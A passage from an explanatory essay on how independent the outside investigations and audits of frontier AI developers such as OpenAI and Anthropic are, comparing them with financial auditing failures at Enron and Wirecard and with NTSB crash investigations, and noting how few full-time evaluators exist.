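Mother Jones, which disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, went further and argued that no investigation is truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The principle is sound, but applying it strictly would rule out nearly all the inside evidence the public has, including METR's findings at Anthropic. Readers can keep more of that evidence by judging each finding against the terms that affected it. For instance, a company's control over staff interviews matters a lot for a claim about its culture, and much less for a test that the evaluator ran on the model itself.

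### Audits, and what accounting got wrong

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels to show how much a reader must trust the company to accept an audit's conclusion. The levels range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper suggests the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. OpenAI's new agreements are closer to the bottom of the scale than the top, because they cover fixed periods and the company controls most of the evidence.

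Financial auditing is the usual model for AI audits. Every listed company has to let outside auditors examine its books. The auditors follow standards the company didn't write, and they see confidential records without publishing them. AI has no equivalent standards yet, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

But accounting also shows the danger of conflicts of interest. A company normally pays its own auditor and may buy other services from the same firm. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of its debt. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect the auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture combines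 the roles that this law was meant to separate.

Even when the roles are separate, an audit can fail if the auditor accepts the client's version of the evidence. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had signed off the accounts for years, and had for a time relied on documents from a trustee instead of getting confirmation from the bank that supposedly held the money. An AI evaluator makes the same kind of mistake if it accepts the company's selection of transcripts without checking what is missing. The investigators at OpenAI checked for missing material by tracing random messages back to their authors, which is one of the best features of their method.

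METR avoids the accountants' main conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still depends on companies to invite it back. A law that required access would reduce this dependence, as would a rule that let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

Some critics want AI incidents to be investigated the way air crashes are. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms, and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The commenter suggested that if companies won't offer this access, a law could compel them to once an incident is severe enough. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar comparison in The Indian Express, pointing out that outside assessors have access to nuclear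 and aviation systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

The NTSB also needs manufacturers' help, because they know their aircraft best. But it can subpoena evidence, and it writes the findings itself. The investigators at OpenAI also wrote their own findings, but they had to ask for the evidence and couldn't follow it past 13 July.

### Too few people

Even if a law required access, there would be very few full-time evaluators to use it. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI would be 30% to 40% of the staff that Brundage and colleagues thought Apollo had at the start of 2026, though Apollo may have grown since. Another developer that wanted the same service from Apollo would soon have to wait.

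Lack of money has constrained evaluators for years. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) says the organisation was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but still looking for long-term donors who would give at least a million dollars a year, and that its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising. A developer that considers paying over $5 billion for one interpretability company could easily fund every nonprofit evaluator, but evaluators that took the money would be paid by the company they were checking, as Arthur Andersen was by Enron.

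The shortage also makes separate findings less independent than they look. Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated OpenAI, are also prominent forecasters of how fast AI will improve. METR, with help from Redwood, has produced much of the best outside evidence about both leading developers. Its researchers have been open about their uncertainty and have published results they didn't expect. But if they share a blind spot, hardly anyone else has seen enough of the evidence to notice it.
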